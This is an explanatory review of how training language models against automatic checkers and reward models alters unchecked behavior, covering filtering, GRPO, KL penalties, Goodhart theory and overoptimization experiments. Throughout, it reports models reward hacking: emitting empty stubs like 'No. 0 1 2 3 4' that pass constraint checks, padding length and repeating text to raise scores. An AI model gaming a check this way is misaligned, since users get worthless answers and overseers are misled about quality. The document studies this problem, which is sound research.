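# Does training a language model against one checked property change its unchecked behavior?

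## Checkers, unchecked behavior and three ways to use a check

Developers often fine-tune language models using a checker, a program or model that automatically scores an output for one property, such as keeping to a word limit, giving the correct final answer or passing tests. That property is the checked property, and everything else about the model's behavior is unchecked. An output can pass the check while being worthless in every other respect. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They asked the model for an explanation, and three other language models, acting as judges, gave the answer an average of 9.33 out of 10. When they added to the same request a requirement to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This reply passed the check but explained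 nothing, and the judges gave it 2.00.

The program that passed this reply takes only the constraint and the reply as input, not the request. The check alone doesn't determine how training against it would change a model's replies. Training could make empty replies more common, leave the explanations as they were, or even improve them if practice under tight constraints makes the model better at following instructions in general.

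### What checkers score and what they leave out

The simplest checkers are short programs that test format and wording. IFEval, the most popular test of whether models follow such constraints, has 25 constraint templates. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) added 58 more in its benchmark, IFBench, including one that requires a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions. A short Python function can test each constraint, but it doesn't check whether the text is true, useful or even on topic.

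For mathematics, the usual checker is answer matching. A program extracts the final answer from the output, puts it into a standard form and compares it with an answer key. The reasoning isn't scored, so a right answer reached by mistaken reasoning gets the same score as one reached by a valid argument. Calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, isn't scored either, so a lucky guess stated with total certainty gets full marks. The comparison itself can also be wrong. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used answer matchers on rewrites of correct answers that were mathematically identical to the original, some differing only by a period at the end. The matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. One of the four also accepted 10,001 where the key had 10,000, because it tolerated any error of up to one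 part in ten thousand.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that passing the public tests is necessary but not sufficient for correct code, since the program may fail on untested inputs. Even a complete set of tests would not measure readability or, usually, speed and security. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, cites a benchmark of web back ends on which attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly. A static analyzer, which inspects code without running it and counts known kinds of problem, can check some of these properties. It cannot determine whether the program works correctly, and Kadam's review of 628 studies found fixes that passed the analyzer but did not satisfy reviewers.

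Proof checkers are the strictest type of checker. Lean, the best known, verifies every step of a formal proof, but someone first has to translate the problem into Lean's language. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, points out that Lean certifies only the formal statement. Lean can't check whether that statement captures the intended problem.

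A learned reward model, by contrast, is trained on human preferences or labels to predict how good an output is. It is meant to score everything about the output at once, so its designers leave nothing out on purpose. It misses whatever it failed to learn, and nobody has a list of those gaps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a learned reward model as an approximation with holes that the model being trained can find. Language models prompted to act as judges have holes too. Gupta and Joshi report that some approved a response consisting of a single colon.

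The guide prefers rule-based checkers because they are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". When a request needs an explanation, a count of numbers is a proxy far from the goal, even if the count is reliable. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the gold reward is the score that stands in for what people really want. Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. Overoptimization means pushing the proxy reward so far that the gold reward falls.

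### Three ways to use a check

A developer with a checker can filter outputs, train on the outputs that pass, or use the checker's score as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training models after they first learn to predict text, covers all three.

**Filtering at inference** does not change the model. The developer draws several outputs for one prompt, runs the checker on each, and returns one that passes or the one that ranks highest. If one output in five passes, a batch of sixteen contains at least one that does about 97% of the time. This method is commonly called best-of-n or rejection sampling. Lambert stresses that best-of-n "does not modify the underlying model" and reserves the name rejection sampling for a procedure that does, so readers can't tell from the name alone which of the two a paper used.

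**Training on filtered outputs** starts the same way. The developer picks a set of prompts, draws several outputs for each from the current model, scores them and keeps the best. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to make the kept outputs more probable, token by token. This step doesn't use the checker. It trains the model on whole outputs, including their length, tone and mistakes, without any information about which feature got them selected.

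The selection can also shift the mix of prompts. Lambert works through a toy case with five prompts and four outputs each. Taking the best output per prompt keeps all five prompts, but taking the five best outputs overall keeps two for the third prompt and none for the fifth. A pass/fail checker can have the same effect, since a prompt whose outputs all fail adds nothing to the training set.

**Reinforcement learning** uses the checker's score on the model's own outputs as the reward. When the score comes from an automatic check of this kind, the name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common version, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, goes like this:

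1. Draw a group of outputs for one prompt from the current model.
2. Run the checker on each, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each output's score, and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights to make outputs above the average more probable and outputs below it less probable.
5. Penalize the model for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training.
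6. Repeat with fresh outputs from the updated model.

Suppose two outputs out of eight pass. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing output gets a value of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Lambert explains that GRPO gives every token in an output the same value, so the whole text gets credit, not just the part that satisfied the checker. That value depends only on the score, so unchecked properties don't affect it. If one of the two passing outputs were a careful explanation with exactly five numbers in it and the other were "No. 0 1 2 3 4", both would get +1.73. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including errors.

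The penalty in step 5 usually uses KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. To estimate it, one samples outputs from the new model, divides each output's probability under the new model by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat means that the new model's outputs are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the new model as under the reference model. Lambert notes that this version of KL divergence most heavily penalizes outputs that the reference model would almost never have produced.

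The penalty restrains all change, whether good or bad. It gives unchecked properties some protection, but a small total change can still include a large change in one property. Developers also increasingly train without it. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among recent examples. He also worked on a training recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal. There, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version left it out.

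### Three kinds of change

People tend to lump together everything that goes wrong with a checked model, although the remedies differ.

A checker error occurs when the checker passes an output that lacks the property it is meant to test. The answer 10,001 for 10,000 is one. A better checker would fix it. (Wrongly rejecting a good output is a separate fault, and it can shape behavior as well. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model took to answering in Chinese because the checker was rejecting answers in English.)

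The checker makes no error on "No. 0 1 2 3 4", since the count is right. When training or filtering makes such replies more common, it causes a change within checked outputs, meaning that the outputs have the checked property but another of their properties has changed. A more accurate counter would not prevent this. Yoon and colleagues found such a change after reinforcement learning on constraints of this type. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points out of 10 even on prompts that the model had passed both before and after training.

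The line between these two depends on what the checker is for. Gupta and Joshi observe that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false pass if the designer wants valid reasoning. If the designer wants only correct answers, it is a true pass with bad reasoning. It therefore helps to define the checked property narrowly, as what the program was built to test, before deciding which kind of change has occurred.

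Spread to unchecked prompts is a change in behavior on prompts where the checker never ran. A model trained to respect word limits might start giving curt answers to people who set no limit. Something like this may have happened to one of Pyatkin and colleagues' models, whose score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after training on constraints. Spread can also go much further than style. Fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples of one kind is called narrow fine-tuning. When those examples are flawed, the model can become broadly harmful or deceptive, which is called emergent misalignment.

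Filtering at inference can return an output that the checker should have failed. It can also change what the returned outputs are like without changing the model's weights. Suppose that out of 100 replies to the five-numbers request, 90 are proper explanations and 10 are stubs. Each explanation has a 5% chance of containing exactly five numbers, and each stub has a 50% chance. On average, 4.5 explanations and 5 stubs will pass, so stubs make up a tenth of all replies but just over half of those that pass.

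Filtering does not change the model, so its outputs on a prompt with no filter attached follow the same distribution as before. The only exception is when a filtered reply stays in the conversation and influences later turns. Neither form of training guarantees that unchecked behavior will stay the same, because both adjust the weights the model uses to answer every other prompt.

### What a sound test needs

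To show that training against a check changed an unchecked property, a study has to measure that property before and after training. Yet only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any aspect of code quality beyond the one they set out to improve. Comparing passing outputs from before and after training can reveal a change within checked outputs, but detecting spread requires prompts on which the checker never ran.

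A before-and-after comparison still cannot separate the effect of the check from the effect of training itself. That requires a control with the same starting model, prompts and amount of training, but without the information from the check. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with random rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so nearly three quarters of that gain was available without the checker. The cause is still disputed, though benchmark contamination is one possible explanation, and models from other families gained little or got worse. Similarly, if calibration drops as much under random rewards as under real ones, the check did not cause the drop. When a model is trained on filtered outputs, the control is to train on randomly picked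 outputs instead. Lambert's companion code includes such a control for each run on the best-scoring outputs.

The measure must also be independent of the checker. In Kadam's experiments, feeding a static analyzer's warnings back to the model beat best-of-n sampling only on the analyzer's own counts, but a language model judge rated the resulting code lower on every model tested. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together carried about as much information as two independent votes.

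## What theory predicts for properties left out of the reward

A developer who keeps only the outputs that pass a check will usually shift their other properties too. Short algebra gives the size of each shift, which depends on how that property correlates with passing the check in the model's existing outputs. The developer can therefore estimate the shift from samples before training.

### Exact filtering

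Take a single prompt and draw outputs from the reference model until one passes. Let c be 1 for an output that passes and 0 for one that fails, and let u be the output's score on some unchecked quality. E stands for an average over the reference model's outputs. Failing outputs add nothing to E[uc], so the mean of u among passing outputs is E[uc] / P(pass). The covariance of u and c, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together, is E[uc] − E[u]·P(pass). Dividing it by P(pass) gives the shift in quality:

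E[u | pass] − E[u] = Cov(u, c) / P(pass)

Filtering multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, 1/P(pass), so the KL divergence from the reference model is −log P(pass).

Suppose that 20% of outputs pass, with a mean quality of 5 out of 10, and the other 80% average 7. The overall mean is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6, so keeping only the outputs that pass lowers mean quality by 1.6 points. The covariance between passing and quality gives the same result: it is 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 × 6.6 = −0.32, and dividing by the pass rate of 0.2 gives −1.6. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. If only 1% of outputs passed, with the same averages, quality would fall by 1.98 points and the divergence would be 4.61 nats.

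Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a softer version of this filter as its target. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, give a proof. The best possible policy (the model's distribution over outputs) is the reference policy π₀ with each output's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward and then rescaled. Write it as π₀·exp(βr), where r is the reward and β is one divided by the coefficient on the penalty, so a weak penalty means a large β. The average of u under this policy is the sum of u·π₀·exp(βr) over all outputs, divided by the sum of π₀·exp(βr). Differentiating brings down a factor of r and leaves E[ru] − E[r]·E[u], which is a covariance again:

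dE[u] / dβ = Cov(r, u)

Here the averages run over the outputs of the current policy, not the reference model. For the example above, the formula gives this path:

| β | Outputs that pass | Mean quality | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6.6 | 0 |
| 1.39 | 50% | 6.0 | 0.22 |
| 2.77 | 80% | 5.4 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 100% | 5.0 | 1.61 |

More than a third of the loss comes in the first 0.22 nats, but the KL divergence still limits how far a property can move. If a property is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, its mean can move by at most σ√(2K) at a KL divergence of K nats. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves this bound for reward gains.

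The sign of an unchecked property's covariance with the check determines whether selection raises or lowers that property. If a model's correct answers also tend to be its clearer ones, selecting for correctness improves clarity. A property uncorrelated with the check keeps its mean, and a negatively correlated one gets worse. With a pass/fail check, the property's averages within the passing and failing groups stay fixed as selection gets stronger, so the direction of change stays the same. With a graded reward, the direction can reverse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger.

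Filtering at inference picks among outputs to the same prompt, so its effect on quality depends on the covariance between passing and quality within each prompt. Pooling all the prompts can give a misleading estimate of this covariance. Easy prompts may have both higher pass rates and better answers, which makes passing and quality look positively correlated even if the passing outputs are worse within each prompt.

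### Why training can do worse

Exact filtering determines the proportions among passing outputs, but the reward alone does not. Suppose the passing outputs in the example are half careful answers that score 9 and half empty stubs that score 1, for a mean of 5. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that any policy with all its probability on passing outputs maximizes the reward. A model that writes only careful answers, one that writes only stubs and one that matches the exact filter therefore all receive the same reward.

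With a KL penalty toward the reference model, policies that always pass no longer score equally. Each has a KL divergence from the reference model of 1.61 nats plus its own divergence from the exactly filtered distribution. Writing only stubs or only careful answers, in their original proportions, adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This has little effect at common settings. With a coefficient of 0.001, the value that Yoon and colleagues used, an extra 0.69 nats lowers the score about as much as a drop of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate.

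Without a strong anchor, the outcome depends on how training redistributes probability among outputs. In the simplest case, the model has a separate adjustable score for each possible output. A policy-gradient step (a change to the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward) then widens the gap between two passing outputs whenever one is already more probable. There are far fewer possible stubs than possible 300-word explanations, so a typical stub would be more probable than a typical explanation even if the two groups were equally common, and training would widen that gap. Real networks share weights among similar outputs, so rewarding one explanation also raises the probability of others, which weakens the effect. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) describes a related tendency for single tokens, in which rewarding passing outputs and penalizing failing ones both push probability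 toward the next token the model already ranks first.

A KL penalty doesn't determine what happens to unchecked properties either, because the model may be unable to represent the exactly filtered distribution. In the earlier five-numbers request, a tenth of replies were stubs, and half of those passed, compared with 5% of the explanations. Exact filtering keeps some explanations and gives a KL divergence of 2.35 nats from the original model. If the model can easily learn to write stubs more often but can't learn to count any better, it earns the most reward by writing only stubs. The KL divergence is then 2.30 nats, nearly the same as with exact filtering, but only half of the replies pass and none are explanations.

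*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this argument. A model that writes token by token can easily memorize one passing output, since it only has to learn the next token at each position. The paper predicts, qualitatively, that when the model cannot reach the filtered distribution and the penalty is small, the best policy it can reach tends toward a few memorized outputs. This would reduce variety, but whether quality also falls depends on which outputs survive.

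Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) defends the filtered distribution as a target and attributes the loss to the form of KL divergence that training uses to approach it, since other divergences preserve more variety. The first account fits training without a KL penalty, where the objective contains no filtered target, while the second fits training that keeps the penalty.

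Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to name what the reward leaves out. Let x be the request, y the response and c now the event that the response meets the constraint:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

The checker's score includes only the first factor. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone. The response "No. 0 1 2 3 4" scores perfectly on the first factor but very low on the second.

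The usual KL penalty restores only part of the missing factor. It compares the new model with a reference model that sees the constraint as well as the request, and that reference model may already tend to write stubs. Yoon and colleagues tried stronger penalties on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. At a coefficient of 0.05, quality returned to its starting value of 3.98, but the share of prompts with every constraint met rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. At 0.001, that share rose to 41.4%, but quality fell to 2.16.

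Adding the missing factor to the reward also failed. When Yoon and colleagues gave passing responses a bonus for high average log-likelihood per token under the request alone, the model learned to repeat itself. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell to 1.91, lower than with only the checker's reward. Likelihood is a fairly poor proxy for quality at the extremes, because repetitive text is very predictable. Training finds such text because it searches for whatever scores highest, rather than sampling from the distribution that Bayes' rule describes.

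### How changes reach unchecked prompts

So far the argument has concerned one prompt at a time, but training on one prompt can also change answers to others through the shared weights. Consider a step on output y to prompt x. It changes the weights by η·A·∇log π(y | x), where η is the step size and A is the output's value relative to its group, such as the +1.73 for a passing output in the earlier GRPO example. The gradient ∇log π(y | x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output's log-probability. To first order, the log-probability of an output y′ to a different prompt x′ then changes by

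Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · A · ⟨∇log π(y′ | x′), ∇log π(y | x)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the weight changes that make a passing stub more probable also make curt replies to other prompts more probable, the inner product is positive. If it is zero, reinforcing the stub doesn't change the probability of curt replies to first order, and if it is negative, curt replies become rarer.

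*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, derives the one-step formula. It also proves that, to first order, training on the first example affects the second as much as training on the second affects the first. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on stopping models from refusing harmless requests, uses a finer breakdown that Ren and Sutherland published in 2024. Their breakdown has three parts: the push from the training example, the similarity of the two inputs as the network represents them, and the model's current prediction on the second input. That version applies directly only to the first token of a response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends it to whole responses.

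Supervised training on filtered outputs can spread to unchecked properties in the same way. The average of ∇log π over a model's own outputs is zero. Substituting ∇log π for u in the covariance identity therefore shows that its average over passing outputs is the gradient of the pass rate, divided by the pass rate. So on any one prompt, the first supervised step on newly sampled, filtered outputs points, on average, in the same direction as a policy-gradient step. The two methods can diverge later because reinforcement learning keeps sampling new outputs from the changed model. Filtering at inference doesn't change the weights, so the formula gives exactly zero.

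The formula shows how training on one property can change unchecked behavior, but predicting the sign or size of the change requires measuring the gradients. The formula also covers only one small step of plain gradient descent, while real training takes thousands of steps, usually with an optimizer that rescales each weight's update. Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, so early measurements have some value. A KL penalty offers little direct protection against changes in unchecked behavior, because developers normally compute it on the training prompts, and behavior on other prompts can drift without adding to the penalty.

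### Properties that compete for a limited resource

Economists studied a version of this problem before language models existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests don't measure. In their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and pay can depend only on the measured task.

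The best bonus for the measured task depends on how it interacts with the unmeasured one. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. Let C₁₂ be how much effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ how fast the unmeasured task's own marginal cost rises. The bonus is proportional to B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. It should therefore be smaller, perhaps negative, if the tasks are substitutes (C₁₂ > 0), and larger if they are complements (C₁₂ < 0), meaning that work on one makes the other easier.

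Their best-known result is that a fixed wage is the best contract when three conditions hold: the tasks draw on a single pool of attention, the job is worthless if the unmeasured task gets none, and the worker will do a fair amount of work without a bonus. Any bonus, however small, would then pull all the attention to the measured task.

The last assumption carries over well, since a reference model already writes decent explanations without being rewarded for them. The assumption of a single pool of attention fits less well. A language model has no private cost of effort, and a long explanation can include exactly five numbers without displacing other content. Under a twenty-word limit, however, every word used for one purpose is unavailable for another. The worker in the economic model also shifts all their attention as soon as the bonus appears, while training changes a language model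 only as far as its sampled outputs allow. The theory therefore gives a reason to ask whether two properties are substitutes or complements, but it doesn't justify leaving every partly measured task unrewarded.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system that optimizes some of the things people care about and ignores the rest. In the model, a state of the world has several attributes. People want more of each, but a shared resource constraint limits them. The system maximizes a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Under further conditions, optimizing any such proxy eventually pushes people's well-being below any given level.

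The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises both to 7.07 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1.

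The theorem needs three things that training against a checker often lacks:

- **Forced trade-offs.** Once the constraint binds, more of one attribute means less of another. Many text properties don't compete in this way.
- **An objective without a plateau.** The proxy must keep rising with each attribute it covers. A pass/fail score stops at 1, so the reward gives no reason to sacrifice anything more once every output passes.
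- **A very low floor.** At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh all the gains. Quality on a ten-point scale can't fall without limit, although a stub shows that it can get close to the bottom.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. The first is for the system to hold the omitted attributes constant. Gains in the proxy are then real gains, provided the proxy values the other attributes as people do. A KL penalty is a crude attempt to hold the omitted attributes constant. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy to include whatever they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement for small changes if the system is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only to gain on the proxy. The practical equivalent would be to pause training at intervals, measure the unchecked properties and change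 the reward.

### Whether any partial reward is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy reward never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. They call such a pair of rewards unhackable and any other pair hackable.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows fixed plans. If the robot can act randomly, this proxy becomes hackable too, because it can score worse behavior higher. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times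 out of ten, gets a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomized policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable, meaning no change in policy raises one while lowering the other, only if both rank every policy identically or one is constant. Expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and two nonconstant linear functions conflict somewhere in any region with volume unless they point the same way. The result still holds among policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, because that set has volume too.

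The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models, even though they choose tokens at random. The policies that a network can represent form a thin surface in the space of all policies, with no volume in the sense the theorem requires, and Skalse and colleagues show that such sets sometimes allow unhackable pairs of rewards. This hardly matters in practice, because two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. In the running example, the reference model passes 20% of the time with quality 6.6, and the exact filter passes every time with quality 5.0, so the pass rate and quality are a hackable pair.

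The larger weakness is that a conflicting pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never encounter that pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way, but a policy that did so would still count as a conflict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. This is close to the covariance rule, because a positive correlation under the reference model means that the first small step of exact reweighting raises the true reward. For a pass/fail check, every later step along that path raises it too.

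### What a KL penalty can guarantee

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether staying close to the reference model makes an imperfect reward safe to optimize. They treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The answer depends on how common extreme errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a huge value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

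With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference model stays small. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their frequency to 1% increases the average reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Making errors above a million occur in one output in 100,000 gives the same increase with only about 0.0003 nats. The KL divergence can shrink toward zero while the average true value stays no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The term describes optimization that fails to improve the true value, which is milder than making the average output worse.

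If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without bound. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice, and they give a simple example where the result fails without it. In the example, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error is random with mean zero for outputs of middling value, and exactly zero for very good and very bad ones. The error is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, but the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors, so strong enough selection returns average true value to its starting level.

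They also looked for heavy tails in two learned reward models, but the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found only modest rewards. Using the best sequence in 1% of outputs would require about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not search every possible sequence, so some with higher rewards may exist.

A pass/fail checker rules out this failure because its error can never exceed 1. With an open-ended score, such as the number of times faster a program runs, an exploit that skipped the computation could score in the millions. Even with a bounded reward, unchecked properties can get worse for other reasons. In the filtering example, the reward never exceeded 1 and the checker made no errors, but quality still fell by 1.6 points.

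## Experiments with a hidden true reward: reward-model overoptimization

To apply the covariance rule, a developer needs a measure of what people really want. For open-ended answers, that usually means paying people to compare them, and tracking how the measure changes during optimization takes many comparisons. To avoid this cost, researchers replace the people with a large reward model, called the gold model, and train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on a limited sample of its judgments. They then optimize a language model against the proxy and score the results with the gold model, which isn't used in the optimization. If the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the outputs have become worse in some way that the proxy doesn't measure.

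Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. To make training data, they took pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and held out a tenth for validation. They then optimized language models against the proxies with best-of-n and with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that resembles GRPO but estimates the expected score with a separate network instead of a group average.

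### Where the gold score peaks

The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the initial one. Two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce that rate. Both depend on the method and the proxy, and larger proxies have a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

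They calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n directly from n. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw has a uniform density of 1, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over these best draws. The average of log u among them is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

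*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. The bound is nearly exact when the n draws rarely include duplicates, as with most long answers, but it can be far too high when there are few distinct outputs. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. A pass/fail checker imposes a similar ceiling. In the earlier example with a 20% pass rate, that ceiling was 1.61 nats, but the formula already gives 1.84 nats at n = 16.

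Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. The best-of-n gain then peaks at 1.25, where α − 2βd = 0. This occurs at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. Sixteen samples already give a gain of 0.99, nearly four fifths of the maximum, and at n = 60,000 the gain has fallen only to 1.16. Best-of-n overoptimizes slowly because its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

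Gao and colleagues suspect that the gold score falls because optimization produces outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, where the proxy's scores stop tracking the gold model's. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Normally distributed noise in the proxy would not cause this fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance. Each point gained on the proxy then brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never drops. This argument does not hold if the noise is heavy-tailed.

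### How reinforcement learning spends its KL

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize the proxy. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

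Later work is consistent with these results. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest reward any method could reach at each KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well short.

As with exact filtering, the trained model's extra KL is its divergence from the ideal distribution, which here is the exponentially reweighted reference model with the same average reward. This extra KL measures change that the reward didn't require, which could be in length, tone, variety or any other unchecked property.

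In the original experiments, a KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score at that divergence. In effect, the penalty only stopped training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

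### Longer answers

Response length is the best-documented unchecked property in this setting. Developers don't intend to reward length, but reward models learn to reward it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* examined 14 common preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones.

That 2024 paper suggests that people tend to favor detailed answers when they label data, and that the reward model then learns to use length as a shortcut. Some of the preference for longer answers may be justified, since *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones.

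In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three tasks: answering general questions (WebGPT), answering technical questions (Stack) and conversation (RLCD). They grouped outputs by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band, where gains can't come from moving to longer answers.

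| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a score for how close an answer came to a target length. This did about as well as the learned reward when language models judged the answers. Any bias the judges have toward long answers doesn't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, training on length gave shorter answers than picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model (118 tokens versus 141), but a higher win rate (56% versus 48%). Training on length had apparently improved other properties of the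 answers. Without the KL penalty, the win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model learns to add description instead.

They also tried to remove the length bias. Tripling the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens but lost much of the reward gain. Balancing the preference data by length lowered the WebGPT reward model's correlation with length from 0.72 to −0.13. Its accuracy at predicting preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

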